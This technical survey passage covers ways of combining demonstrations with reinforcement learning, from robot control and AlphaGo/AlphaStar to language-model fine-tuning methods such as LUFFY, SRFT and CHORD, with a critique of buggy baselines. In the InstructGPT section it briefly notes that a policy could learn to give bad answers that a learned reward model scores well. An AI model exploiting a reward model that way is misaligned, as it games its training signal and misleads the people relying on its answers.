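Later methods let the agent's results determine how much it imitates. Shenfeld, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *TGRL*, train a second agent on rewards alone and require the main agent to do at least as well. Their demonstrator is a teacher that can label any state the agent reaches. The imitation weight is

$$\lambda = \frac{\lambda_{max}}{1+m}, \qquad m \leftarrow m - \mu\,\big(\eta_{main} - \eta_{reward\ only}\big)$$

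where m can't fall below zero and μ is a step size. If the reward-only agent is ahead, m rises and the main agent imitates less. With λ_max = 1, the weight is 0.5 when m = 1 and 0.1 when m = 9.

This also helps when the teacher has information the agent can't observe. In one task, the agent has to press a button to find out where the goal is. The teacher already knows where it is, so it never presses the button, and an agent that only imitates the teacher takes the wrong turn half the time. Rewards can teach the agent to press the button if the imitation weight is low enough.

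The comparison only detects whether imitation is worse than no imitation. Suppose the reward-only agent never finds a reward, while the main agent walks with a stride of 50 cm and earns 90. Because the main agent earns far more, its imitation weight stays at the maximum and the stride never reaches 60. The method also has to train two policies, and half of the practice runs come from the reward-only agent.

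LOGO, the method in *Reinforcement Learning with Sparse Rewards using Guidance from Offline Demonstration* (Rengarajan, Vaidya and colleagues, 2022), limits how far the demonstrator can move the policy in one update. It first makes an ordinary policy-gradient update. It then moves the policy as close to the demonstrator's as possible within a small region around the updated policy, and this region shrinks during training.

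They prove that the second step can speed up learning as long as the demonstrator's actions are better than the agent's by a fixed margin in every state. Once this no longer holds, the possible harm from each guidance step is proportional to the size of the region, so shrinking the region removes it. Requiring the margin in every state is demanding. The damaged advice in the key-and-door tasks might fail this condition early, because an agent could learn to pick up the key while still needing help to find the box.

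*Constrained Style Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations under Task Optimality* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2025) swaps the roles of the two terms. Its walking robots imitate the demonstrations as closely as they can while keeping at least a set share of the best task reward achieved so far. In the stride example, a share of 90% would allow a stride of 50 cm. The user chooses how much reward to give up and doesn't have to know how far the demonstrator is from the best policy.

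They tested this on a simulated humanoid that had to climb stairs and cross stepping stones, with demonstrations recorded on flat ground. When imitation had a fixed half of the total reward weight, the robot imitated the demonstrations closely but failed on both kinds of terrain. The constrained version's task performance stayed close to that of an agent that didn't imitate, and its movements were more like the demonstrations.

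This approach suits tasks in which the demonstrations provide a style of movement rather than a way to find rewards. Training begins with a phase that uses the task reward alone, to establish what the robot can achieve. With the sparse rewards in Jing and colleagues' experiments, the robot would often earn almost no reward in that phase, so requiring it to keep 90% of that reward would give no protection. Wen and colleagues also acknowledge that their method doesn't separate the useful features of a demonstration from the harmful ones.

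The same is true of the other methods in this section that use one weight or tolerance for all the demonstrations. Zhu and colleagues judge each recorded action, as the Q-filter does, but use several critics and a weight that varies continuously. If the critics' estimates average 5 for the demonstrated action and 4 for the agent's, each with a standard deviation of 1, the probability that the demonstrated action is better is about 76%, so the cloning loss gets a weight of 0.76. If the standard deviations are 0.2, the weight is almost exactly 1. On a block-stacking task, their method reached 92% success, compared with 6.4% for an earlier method after the same amount of practice.

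## Go and StarCraft II: learning from human games and then from self-play

In the 2010s, DeepMind trained AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft II, on huge collections of human games, whereas Jing and colleagues gave their walking robots a single imperfect demonstration. Both programs were trained first with a cross-entropy loss on human moves and then with policy gradients, as many language models later were. In the second phase, they played against other versions of themselves, which is called *self-play*, and the main reward was for winning.

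A later Go program did better without any human games. In StarCraft II, removing the human games left a program that could hardly play.

### AlphaGo: copying first, practice afterwards

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 board, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) trained a network to predict human moves in about 30 million positions from 160,000 games played by strong amateurs on an online server. On positions held out of training, the network predicted the human move 57.0% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier system.

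That is about 184 positions per game, so the data must include the losers' moves as well as the winners'. The cross-entropy loss treats both as correct.

For the second phase, a copy of the network started from the same weights and played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. The result z was +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser, and each move changed the weights ρ in the direction

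$$\Delta\rho \;\propto\; z\,\nabla_\rho \log p_\rho(a \mid s)$$

Unlike cloning, this update makes the loser's moves less probable. AlphaGo used no imitation loss in this phase.

After one day and 1.28 million games, the new network won more than 80% of its games against the imitation network. Without looking ahead, it also won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program at the time. The best earlier network trained only on human moves had won 11% against Pachi.

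### Why the weaker network guided the search better

The finished AlphaGo looked ahead with Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible continuations of the game. At each position, a simulation follows the move with the highest score

$$Q(s,a) + 5\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{n}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

Q is the move's average result so far, between −1 and 1. P is the probability that a policy network gives the move, N is the number of simulations that have taken it, and n is the sum of N over all moves in that position.

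Silver and colleagues found that the imitation network gave better probabilities for this search than the stronger self-play network did. They suggest this is because people consider a varied set of promising moves, whereas reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one.

Under this formula, an untried move has a bonus of 5P√n. The bonus reaches 0.5 after 100 simulations if the network gives the move a probability of 1%, but only after a million if the probability is 0.01%. A network that is very confident in its favourite move can therefore keep the search from examining a better one.

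This explanation is a conjecture, since Silver and colleagues give no figures for the comparison and don't report measuring how varied the two networks' moves were. The constant of 5 might also have happened to suit the imitation network.

AlphaGo's *value network*, which predicts the winner from a position, worked better when it learned from the stronger self-play network's games than from the imitation network's. When trained on human games, it memorised the results, because all the positions in a game share one result. Its error was 0.19 on the training positions and 0.37 on new ones. With 30 million self-play positions, each from a separate game, the errors were 0.226 and 0.234.

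Human habits thus stayed in the finished program through P, even though the second phase of training had no imitation loss. The search could override them, because a move's bonus shrinks as simulations try it. But a good move that people almost never play might still be searched too little.

### AlphaGo Zero: the search as demonstrator

AlphaGo beat the European champion in 2015, and a stronger version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in 2016. The next year, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained AlphaGo Zero without human games, starting from random weights and using only self-play. DeepMind (2017) explained that human knowledge can be too expensive, too unreliable or unavailable.

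AlphaGo Zero still has an imitation loss, but the demonstrator is its own search. Before each move, it runs 1,600 simulations. The network then minimises

$$L = (z-v)^2 - \sum_a \pi(a)\log p(a) + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

where v is the network's prediction of the result z, and the last term is L2 regularisation. The middle term is cross-entropy, with the search probabilities π in place of a human move. Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 60% and move B 10%, but B turns out better in the simulations, and the search spends 1,200 of the 1,600 on it. With π proportional to these counts, the target for B is 75%. The next search then starts from a better network.

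This demonstrator improves along with the learner, unlike a fixed set of recordings, and stays well ahead of it. The final network had an Elo rating of 3,055 without search and 5,185 with it, on a scale where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games.

Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on human moves, using the same loss but with the human move as the target and a lower weight on predicting the result. The table compares the two networks after three days of training, with each guiding a search.

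| Measure | Trained on human moves | Trained by self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Professional players' moves predicted | 54.3% | 49.0% |
| Error in predicting results of professional games | 0.207 | 0.177 |
| Playing strength | Better at first | Better within 24 hours |

The paper's text says that the human-trained network predicted game results better, but the errors in its own table show the opposite.

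When networks are trained by different methods, the one that predicts human moves better is therefore not necessarily the one that plays better. Among networks trained only on human games, the more accurate ones had played better. In the 2016 experiments, a smaller network with 54.6% accuracy won 36% of its games against AlphaGo's policy network, while a larger one with 55.9% accuracy won 67%.

Silver and colleagues infer that AlphaGo Zero may have learned a different kind of strategy from the one people use. It rediscovered several standard corner sequences and later preferred variations that were previously unknown. However, a larger version trained for 40 days was both stronger and matched professionals' moves more often, 51.3% of the time.

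The comparison is between copying alone and self-play alone, so it doesn't test AlphaGo's approach of copying and then practising. AlphaGo Master is a closer test. It used the same learning algorithm and network design as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games, and it lost their match by 11 games to 89. But Master also used handcrafted descriptions of the board and an older way of evaluating positions, so we can't tell from the match how much of the loss was due to starting from human games.

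### AlphaStar: a penalty that stays on

In StarCraft II, players gather resources, build bases and armies, and try to destroy all the opponent's buildings. They act in real time and see only the parts of the map near their own units. Vinyals and colleagues (2017) trained reinforcement learning agents on the full game, but the agents made no significant progress.

Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, therefore first trained AlphaStar on 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%. They then trained it further on 16,000 winning recordings from players rated above 6,200, which is close to the top. This raised its win rate against the game's built-in "elite" bot from 87% to 96% in one match-up. Selecting only wins by highly rated players is a crude quality filter, like the one in Ape-X DQfD. The resulting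 clone ranked above 84% of human players.

AlphaStar then practised against a league of current and past versions of itself. Vinyals and colleagues explain why a good starting point wasn't enough. An agent that has learned to fight with ground units will use aircraft badly if it builds them instead, and it will lose more often, so reinforcement learning discourages aircraft. Discovering that aircraft are useful would take a precise sequence of thousands of steps, which random exploration is very unlikely to produce.

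To keep such options open, AlphaStar pays a penalty throughout training for departing from the human-trained policy. The penalty is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. With the human-trained policy π_H first, it is

$$D(\pi_H \,\Vert\, \pi) = \sum_a \pi_H(a \mid s)\,\log\frac{\pi_H(a \mid s)}{\pi(a \mid s)}$$

This is the cross-entropy loss with the clone's probabilities as labels, apart from a constant. It applies in the states the agent reaches in its own games, so the clone serves as a demonstrator that is always available, though its probabilities may be a poor guide in situations people never reached.

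Suppose the clone builds ground units 95% of the time and aircraft 5%. The penalty for different policies would be:

| Agent's probability of aircraft | Penalty |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0 |
| 0.1% | 0.15 |
| 50% | 0.49 |
| 95% | 2.65 |

The penalty grows without limit as the probability of aircraft approaches zero, which stops the agent from abandoning them. But if aircraft were the best choice in this position, the same penalty would keep the agent from using them as often as it should.

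Human games also supply strategies to follow. During practice, AlphaStar's main agents sometimes receive a summary z of a recorded game, such as its first 20 buildings and units, and earn extra reward for matching it. This z is unrelated to the z in the Go formulas, which is the game result.

The final agents ranked above 99.8% of human players in anonymous online games. They averaged about 6,050 on the game's rating scale, compared with 3,699 for the clone.

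### Removing the human data

Vinyals and colleagues tested each use of human data in a simplified setting, with one map, one match-up and 10 billion training steps. They rated the resulting agents through games against a fixed set of test agents, on a scale where a bot that never acts has a rating of zero.

| Training | Rating |
|---|---|
| Human start, penalty and strategy summaries | 1,540 |
| Human start and penalty | 1,400 |
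| Human start, then reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
| Copying only | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning only, no human data | 149 |

Without human data, the agent was far worse than the game's "very easy" bot, which had a rating of 418. Starting from the clone, reinforcement learning raised the rating by only 84 points. Adding the penalty for departing from human play raised it by another 380, so most of the gain from reinforcement learning depended on that penalty.

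On Jing and colleagues' control tasks, by contrast, cloning followed by reinforcement learning mostly beat the penalty methods. Their demonstrations came from a single run by a half-trained agent, while AlphaStar's penalty uses a policy trained on many players' games, which has far more useful behaviour to preserve.

Two features of the test probably favour the agents with human data. The opponents were agents trained from human games, and some followed particular human strategies. An agent with an unfamiliar style might do worse against them than its general skill would suggest. The test also stopped short of the full 44 days of training, which come to about 190 billion steps at the reported speed of 50,000 steps a second.

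The survey *AI and Wargaming* (2020) notes that AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level, the game's highest league, only when training started from human demonstrations. That is true of the published runs, but Vinyals and colleagues report the result without human data only for the short, simplified version. That result doesn't prove that a full-length run without human data would fail.

### Why the two games gave opposite results

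Both papers compare copying alone with reinforcement learning alone. In Go, self-play overtook copying within a day. In the simplified StarCraft II test, copying was ahead by 787 points.

The most likely reason is that AlphaGo Zero can search. It is given the exact rules, so it can work out the position after any sequence of moves and score a finished game correctly. A position has at most 362 possible moves, including passing, so 1,600 simulations are enough to try each one about four times. The program also adds noise to the network's probabilities for the next move, so that the search can still try moves to which the network assigns a low probability. The search can therefore find better moves than the network would choose alone, and the program uses these moves as training labels.

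AlphaStar chooses among about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step. Many have nearly the same effect, but there are still too many to try them all. AlphaStar also cannot calculate exactly what will happen next, because some of the opponent's units are hidden. Vinyals and colleagues chose not to use search because imperfect models cause difficulties, so AlphaStar had no equivalent of AlphaGo Zero's constantly improving demonstrator.

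Go and StarCraft II may also differ in how often agents receive a reward early in training. Under AlphaGo Zero's rules, even a game of random moves ends with a score and a winner. In StarCraft II, a player loses only when all of their buildings are destroyed, and random play would rarely destroy them all.

These explanations fit the results, but neither paper tests them separately. Go and StarCraft II differ in search, hidden information and number of actions all at once. A direct test would be to train a Go program from random weights without search, or to give a StarCraft II agent an exact simulator.

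### A head start and a lasting pull

Human games can help by giving the learner a better starting point. In the StarCraft II test, the agent that started from human games finished 871 points above the one that didn't. Later practice can remove mistakes in the starting point, as AlphaGo's first day of self-play shows. AlphaStar's league also kept using the human-trained policy, because some of the practice opponents periodically returned to it.

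The **lasting pull** towards human habits is a separate effect, caused by AlphaStar's penalty. The gain of 380 points shows that the penalty did more good than harm over 10 billion steps, but not that the pull is harmless. As in the stride example, a permanent penalty can move the best policy towards an imperfect demonstrator. Measuring that harm would require a version whose penalty fades once the agent plays well, which the ablation doesn't include.

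There are some hints that learning from human games limited AlphaStar. It could select groups of units more flexibly than a person can, but it didn't seem to exploit this, which Vinyals and colleagues attribute to the human data. That was welcome in a contest meant to be fair, but the agent may have left an advantage unused. AlphaStar also finished near the level of its best demonstrators, while AlphaGo Zero went far beyond human play. This difference could equally be due to AlphaStar's limits on speed and vision, or to when its training stopped.

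A smaller project provides similar evidence. *Applying supervised and reinforcement learning methods to create neural-network-based agents* (2021) compared three ways of training a StarCraft II agent, two of which used a KL penalty. The agent trained without the penalty developed the most unusual strategy, even though it continued to learn from human recordings during practice. The paper says this was "presumably" due to the missing penalty, and an unusual strategy isn't necessarily better.

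Sometimes imitating human play is itself the goal. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) applies a similar penalty during move search to make a program play more like a person.

Much depends on the weight of the penalty for departing from the reference policy. *Mastering Multi-Drone Volleyball through Hierarchical Co-Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2025) varied this weight in a self-play system whose reference was an earlier version of the drones' policy, not human data. With a weight of 0.01, performance quickly collapsed, and with no penalty the drones hardly ever won. At 0.0001, some versions won more than half of their games against the earlier policy.

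## Language models: written solutions followed by, or mixed with, reinforcement learning

AlphaGo copied human games and then practised, and most language models that solve mathematical problems train in the same order. A language model writes text one *token* at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. *SRFT* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes this process in reinforcement learning terms. The state is the question plus everything written so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the model itself, which gives every token in its vocabulary a probability.

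A demonstration is a written solution, usually with the reasoning that leads to the answer. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is behaviour cloning on these solutions, with a cross-entropy loss on each token. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model generates its own solutions and a program checks the final answer. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The program does not check the reasoning, and there is no reward before the end of the solution.

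Most current methods for the second stage are policy gradients that don't train a value function with a TD loss. In *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), the model writes several answers to the same question, often eight, and each answer's reward R_i is compared with the others:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

The advantage A_i then multiplies the gradient of the log-probability of every token in that answer. If two of eight answers are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43. Every token in a correct answer gets an advantage of 1.73, and every token in a wrong one gets −0.58. A correct step in a wrong answer therefore becomes less probable along with the mistake.

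Without action values, a hinge loss or a Q-filter has nothing to compare. The group comparison also fails on hard questions. If all eight answers are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Demonstrations are attractive mainly because they can supply a correct answer in such cases.

### InstructGPT and the penalty for leaving the starting point

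OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) is the best-known early example of the two stages. OpenAI first fine-tuned GPT-3 on answers written by people. It then trained a reward model on people's rankings of answers, and used PPO, a policy gradient method, to raise the scores the reward model gave the fine-tuned model's answers. PPO also trains a value network, which serves as the baseline.

The reward in the last step included a KL penalty for moving away from the SFT model. The reward model only estimated what people like, so a policy that moved too far could learn to give bad answers that scored well. The penalty limited this, much as the cloning term in TD3+BC keeps a robot's actions where the critic is reliable. OpenAI also added a likelihood loss on ordinary pre-training text. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this loss as a way to reduce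 regressions on public benchmarks.

InstructGPT's penalty puts the learner's probabilities first in the KL divergence, whereas AlphaStar's puts the clone's first. Suppose the SFT model uses a certain phrasing 5% of the time. If the learner drops it completely, the penalty is only 0.05 in InstructGPT's version but infinite in AlphaStar's. InstructGPT could therefore stop using phrasings from its demonstrations with little penalty, but it was penalized heavily for adopting phrasings that the SFT model almost never used.

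An answer checker is much harder to exploit than a learned reward model, and many recent systems drop the penalty. The three designs below handle the imitation signal in other ways.

### Three ways to mix the two signals

In 2025, several groups proposed *mixed-policy training*, which uses demonstrations and the model's own answers in the same phase. *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced LUFFY, a method that puts the demonstration into the reinforcement batch. For each question, the model writes seven answers, and DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, writes the eighth. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the mean reward of all eight, without dividing by the standard deviation.

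The demonstration's influence then depends on how well the model is already doing. The formula gives these advantages for a demonstration:

| Model's own seven answers | Demonstration correct | Demonstration wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All wrong | 0.875 | 0 |
| Three correct | 0.5 | −0.375 |
| All correct | 0 | −0.875 |

A correct demonstration has the most influence when the model fails and none once the model always succeeds, so no schedule is needed. A wrong demonstration has no effect or becomes less probable, as desired. This result, shown in the last column, is only a prediction, because Yan and colleagues removed the solutions that an automatic checker judged wrong. The formula also gives full credit to a solution that reaches the right answer through bad reasoning.

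LUFFY then adjusts how strongly each token in the demonstration counts. Importance weighting would divide the learner's probability p for the token by the demonstrator's. Yan and colleagues set the demonstrator's probability to 1, which avoids having to compute it. This leaves a weight of p, so the model hardly learns from the tokens that surprise it most. In their tests, its answers also quickly lost variety. They therefore replaced p in the objective with

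$$f(p) = \frac{p}{p+0.1}$$

which gives more weight to improbable tokens.

SRFT keeps LUFFY's mixed group and adds an ordinary SFT loss on the same demonstrations:

$$L = w_{SFT}\,L_{SFT} + L_{RL}^{demo} + L_{RL}^{own}, \qquad w_{SFT} = 0.5\,e^{-H}$$

H is the entropy of the policy. The loss on the model's own answers gives correct ones a weight of 0.1e^H. As entropy falls from 1 to 0, the SFT weight rises from 0.18 to 0.5, and the weight on the model's own correct answers falls from 0.27 to 0.1. Imitation therefore becomes stronger as the model becomes more certain, the opposite of the fading schedules used for robot hands and Minecraft.

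Fu and colleagues tested the weights by fixing each at 1. The average score on five mathematics tests fell from 59.1 to 55.1 when the SFT weight was fixed, and to 56.2 when the weight on the model's own correct answers was fixed. But in their method the SFT weight can never exceed 0.5, so the first result may only mean that 1 is too high. A constant of 0.3 would have been a better comparison.

CHORD, from Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *On-Policy RL Meets Off-Policy Experts*, is closest to the combined objective in other fields:

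$$L = (1-\mu)\,L_{GRPO} + \mu\,L_{SFT}$$

SFT followed by reinforcement learning is the special case in which μ, the weight on the SFT loss, is first 1 and then 0. One version of CHORD lowers μ from 0.9 to 0.05 over 200 steps and leaves it there. The other holds μ at 0.1 and multiplies each token's SFT loss by p(1 − p), where p is the probability the model assigns to the token, so the model learns mainly from tokens with p near 0.5.

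The table shows how strongly each method weights the gradient of log p for a demonstrated token. It leaves out the advantage and μ.

| Model's probability p | Plain SFT | LUFFY before reshaping | LUFFY | CHORD with token weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

A demonstrated token to which the model assigns a probability of 0.01 could reflect a skill the model lacks or a mistake by the demonstrator, and none of these weights distinguish between the two. LUFFY treats it as a skill to learn. CHORD gives the token little weight, which should protect the model from some mistakes but also slows its learning of new methods.

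The designs also differ in how they would treat a wrong demonstration on a question the model can't solve. In LUFFY, the demonstration would have zero advantage and so no weight. SRFT's reinforcement terms would also give it no weight, but the SFT losses in both SRFT and CHORD would still train the model to copy it. The model would then learn mistakes on the questions where its own attempts can't correct them. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that SRFT assumes high-quality demonstrations and leave imperfect ones to future work.

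CHORD's tests used 5,000 demonstrations and 20,000 practice questions. On AMC, a set of problems from American school competitions, pure reinforcement learning scored 52.1, and SFT followed by reinforcement learning scored 58.4 at best. CHORD scored 60.8 with the falling μ and 62.5 with token weights. A fixed μ without token weights did worse than the falling μ and sometimes worse than pure reinforcement learning.

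### The baselines were broken

These papers reported that mixing supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with reinforcement learning worked better than doing SFT first and reinforcement learning second. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) found that software bugs had weakened the SFT baselines in several of these comparisons.

The larger bug entered DeepSpeed, a library for training large networks, in September 2024. To save memory, trainers split each batch into smaller pieces and add up the gradients before updating the model. When the optimiser ran on the computer's main processor, DeepSpeed passed it only the gradients from the first piece, without crashing. With eight pieces, seven eighths of the batch would have had no effect.

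The smaller bug was that training programs averaged the loss within each piece and then averaged those means. If one piece held 1,000 tokens of solutions and another 10,000, each token in the first counted ten times as much as one in the second.

Limozin and colleagues fixed the bugs separately and retrained the SFT baseline on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters. Its average score on six tests was 48.3 with both bugs, 49.1 with only the averaging bug fixed, 53.4 with only the optimiser bug fixed, and 54.0 with both fixed. Training the baseline in a separate program that had neither bug gave 53.8. The mixed-policy methods ran in a program that didn't use DeepSpeed, so the optimiser bug lowered only the baseline's score.

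SRFT's baseline was weak for another reason. Fu and colleagues used a learning rate ten times lower than the other groups and a batch twice as large. A rerun scored 48.3 with those settings and 53.8 with the usual ones. They reported 54.5 for SFT followed by reinforcement learning on their five tests, but the corrected pipeline averages about 62 on the same tests, which is higher than SRFT's own result.

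The next table gives the main comparison. "Other subjects" is the average score on three tests of science and general knowledge, which the training data did not cover. HPT applies SFT to a question when all of the model's answers to it fail, and GRPO otherwise.

| Method | Mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Other subjects, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected SFT | 52.2 | 52.4 | 33.9 |
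| Corrected SFT, then reinforcement | 57.0 | 59.9 | 43.7 |
| LUFFY, rerun | 46.3 | 58.0 | 14.4 |
| SRFT, as published | 53.2 | 62.5 | 16.2 |
| HPT, as published | 52.7 | 59.0 | 21.5 |

In mathematics, training on written solutions first and then with reinforcement learning beat the best mixed method by 3.8 points on Qwen and 22.2 on Llama. A shortened version with 50 reinforcement steps instead of 500 still scored 55.6 with about 55% of the computation that LUFFY needed, so more computation can't explain the lead on Qwen.

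SRFT kept its lead on the other subjects. Most of that lead comes from one test, GPQA-Diamond, where SRFT scored 46.4 and the corrected pipeline 40.6. The test has 198 questions, so the gap is about 11 questions.

The comparison has weaknesses. Limozin and colleagues ran their own pipeline three times but reran only LUFFY and one other mixed method, once each. Their rerun of LUFFY scored 46.3, below its published score of 50.1, so the reproduction may have been imperfect. For the strongest competing methods, SRFT and HPT, the table uses published scores, and those for Llama came from a different prompt format. Still, even LUFFY's published score is below the corrected SFT baseline alone, and a gap of 22 points is far larger than the variation between runs.

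Llama's pre-training included little mathematics, which probably explains the size of that gap. After SFT, it started the reinforcement stage with about 60% of its training answers correct. With LUFFY and the other rerun method, it started near zero and never passed 30%. In a mixed group, only one answer in eight is a demonstration, and the other seven carry almost no information while the model can't solve anything. After a separate SFT stage, the model can already solve some problems when reinforcement learning begins.

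Mixing might still help after a proper SFT stage, as Limozin and colleagues note, but the original papers presented it as a replacement for that stage. Limozin and colleagues also didn't test CHORD. In *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning*, Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025) started mixed methods from a thoroughly fine-tuned model. Ordinary reinforcement learning did best from that starting point, and SRFT's score didn't stabilize.

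### Mixing throughout training

The strongest recent evidence for mixing comes from the work of Song and colleagues, who treat every stage of training as one likelihood loss on a changing mixture of data:

$$L = -\sum_s \lambda_s\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim s}\left[\log \pi(y \mid x)\right]$$

Each source s has a share λ_s, x is the question, and y is the text to imitate. The sources include ordinary text, demonstrations and the model's own correct answers. If two of eight attempts at a question are correct, each of the two gets a weight of 4 and the other six get zero. Reinforcement learning then becomes cloning of the model's own successes, which applies the link between cloning and the policy gradient in reverse. The usual training stages are the special case in which one source at a time has a share of 1.

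Song and colleagues trained a model with 124 million parameters from scratch on general text and logic puzzles. The staged version was trained on general text, then on worked solutions to puzzles, then with reinforcement learning. The unified version mixed the worked solutions into the last part of pre-training and into reinforcement learning. The best unified versions ended with higher accuracy than the best staged version, including on puzzles larger than any in training, although the staged version had been ahead on the standard puzzles before reinforcement learning began. The staged version also did better at some intermediate amounts of compute.

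A second experiment used a model with 760 million parameters that had already finished its earlier training. During practice on mathematics, up to 5% of the tokens came from a mixture of web text, mathematics, code and reasoning. Accuracy in mathematics stayed about level, or fell very slightly as the share grew. The model trained with the mixture became better at predicting held-out text of the same kind, while the staged version got worse. When all the models then practised programming without any mixing, those that had trained on mixtures ended with higher accuracy on both programming tests, although they had started that practice with lower programming accuracy.

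A KL penalty towards the earlier model did not give the same combination of benefits. The strongest penalty reduced forgetting but made the model much less accurate in mathematics.

These results don't contradict those of Limozin and colleagues, because the mixing served different purposes. LUFFY and SRFT were meant to teach a pre-trained model new mathematics from demonstrations during reinforcement learning, without a separate SFT stage. The unified models had already been trained on worked solutions, and later mixing mostly helped them retain and extend what they had learned. A model may therefore need a stage of mostly imitation first, and still benefit from a small share of older data afterwards. Song and colleagues averaged their puzzle results over two runs, and their models were at least nine times smaller than a 7-billion-parameter model, so the size of the benefit at that scale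 is unknown.

### Training on wrong solutions

The comparison by Limozin and colleagues provides little evidence about wrong demonstrations, because the checker had accepted the final answer of every solution in their dataset. Some of the solutions may still contain bad reasoning. The dataset came from Yan and colleagues, who started with 94,000 questions and kept about 46,000 after dropping solutions that were too long or had wrong answers. The puzzle solutions in the unified-training experiments came from a program that had access to the answers.

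In *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) deliberately corrupted demonstrations. They used OLMo-2-1B, a model with 1 billion parameters, and GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems with worked solutions. They first collected the model's errors and sorted them into six kinds, such as using the wrong operator, inventing a number or leaving out a step. A program then inserted errors of one kind into correct solutions and recalculated everything that followed.

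In one problem, the correct steps are 6 × 2 = 12 and 12 × 3/2 = 18. Replacing the division with multiplication makes the second step 12 × 3 × 2 = 72, and the solution ends with 72. Misra and colleagues varied the kind of error, its position and the share of corrupted solutions, from 10% to 100%. They also varied whether the reasoning, the final answer or both were wrong. Including the uncorrupted baseline, this gave 361 datasets. They trained each model on one dataset and then used GRPO to train it on the original questions and correct answers. The scores below count a question as solved if either of two attempts is correct.

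| Demonstrations for SFT | After SFT | After reinforcement |
|---|---|---|
| None | Not applicable | 35.0% |
| Correct solutions | 43.6% | 60.7% |
| All solutions corrupted, average | 13.8% | About 60% |
| Eight sums with wrong results | Not given here | 69.3% |

Corrupting the datasets severely hurt the models' scores after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) but barely lowered them after reinforcement learning. The worst of the 360 corrupted datasets lowered the final score by 1.8 points. Across all the datasets, the score after SFT had essentially no correlation with the final score.

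A badly trained clone can still recover. If every question were equally hard, solving 13.8% of them in two attempts would mean a success rate of about 7% per attempt. In groups of eight attempts, about 45% would then contain at least one correct answer, which is enough for GRPO to learn from. Demonstrations with correct reasoning but a wrong final answer lowered the SFT score the most. But a clone trained on them may still reason well and only misreport the result, which reinforcement learning can correct without teaching any arithmetic.

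This experiment tests the sequential schedule that AlphaGo followed. None of these studies measured how much harm wrong solutions do if they stay in an SFT loss during reinforcement learning, as they would in SRFT or CHORD.

The row with eight sums is the strangest result. These examples were wrong sums such as 655 + 115 = 26, which had the form of a solution but no useful content. Misra and colleagues conclude that the model learns the form of an answer from SFT and the reasoning from reinforcement learning. They suggest that thousands of full solutions limit the model to one style and restrict what it tries later. This is plausible, but the two datasets differ in both size and content, and a run with eight full solutions would have separated the two effects. Eight correct sums led to only 60.9%, 8 points below the wrong ones. There is no obvious reason for correct sums to do worse, so part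 of the difference is probably chance.

The scores also measure only whether the final answer is correct. The model could learn to reach correct answers while keeping a bad reasoning habit, and neither GRPO's reward nor the test would detect it.

### Which errors do lasting damage

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Backtracking is Enough?*, reached a similar result on puzzles, mostly with a 3-billion-parameter model. They trained it with reinforcement learning, collected its solutions to new puzzles and separated the correct ones from the incorrect. They then trained fresh copies of the original model on either the correct or the incorrect solutions, followed by reinforcement learning. The model produced no correct Sudoku solutions, so only seven of the eight tasks allow a comparison. On six of the seven, training on incorrect solutions changed the final result in the same direction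 as training on correct ones.

Shuffling the solutions, so that each was still well written but belonged to a different puzzle, was far worse. On two of the tasks, the models gained negligible reward over 60 to 80 updates and then stopped improving. Cai and colleagues found that the models had memorised false links between questions and answers, which reinforcement learning couldn't undo. A wrong solution still teaches the model to work on the question it was given, which a shuffled one teaches it to ignore. The nonsense sums that Misra and colleagues used also repeated the numbers in the question, which fits this explanation.

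This is partly because a solution with a wrong answer rarely has every step wrong. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) reports that most of the failed solutions it examined contained partly correct reasoning. *Shape of Thought* (2025) found that SFT on a stronger model's solutions, all with wrong final answers, could give better results than SFT on correct solutions written by people. The model's solutions were closer to how the learner already wrote, and many of their steps were valid.

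Deliberate mistakes can be useful if the solution corrects them. Cai and colleagues wrote programs that generated solutions with a chosen number of *backtracks* (wrong turns that the solution later undoes). The table shows the accuracy of the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model after SFT and practice.

| Puzzle | No backtracks | One | Two (five for Sudoku) | Three (ten for Sudoku) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
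| Arc 1D, finding a pattern in a row of cells | 90.1% | 86.9% | 86.1% | 84.8% |
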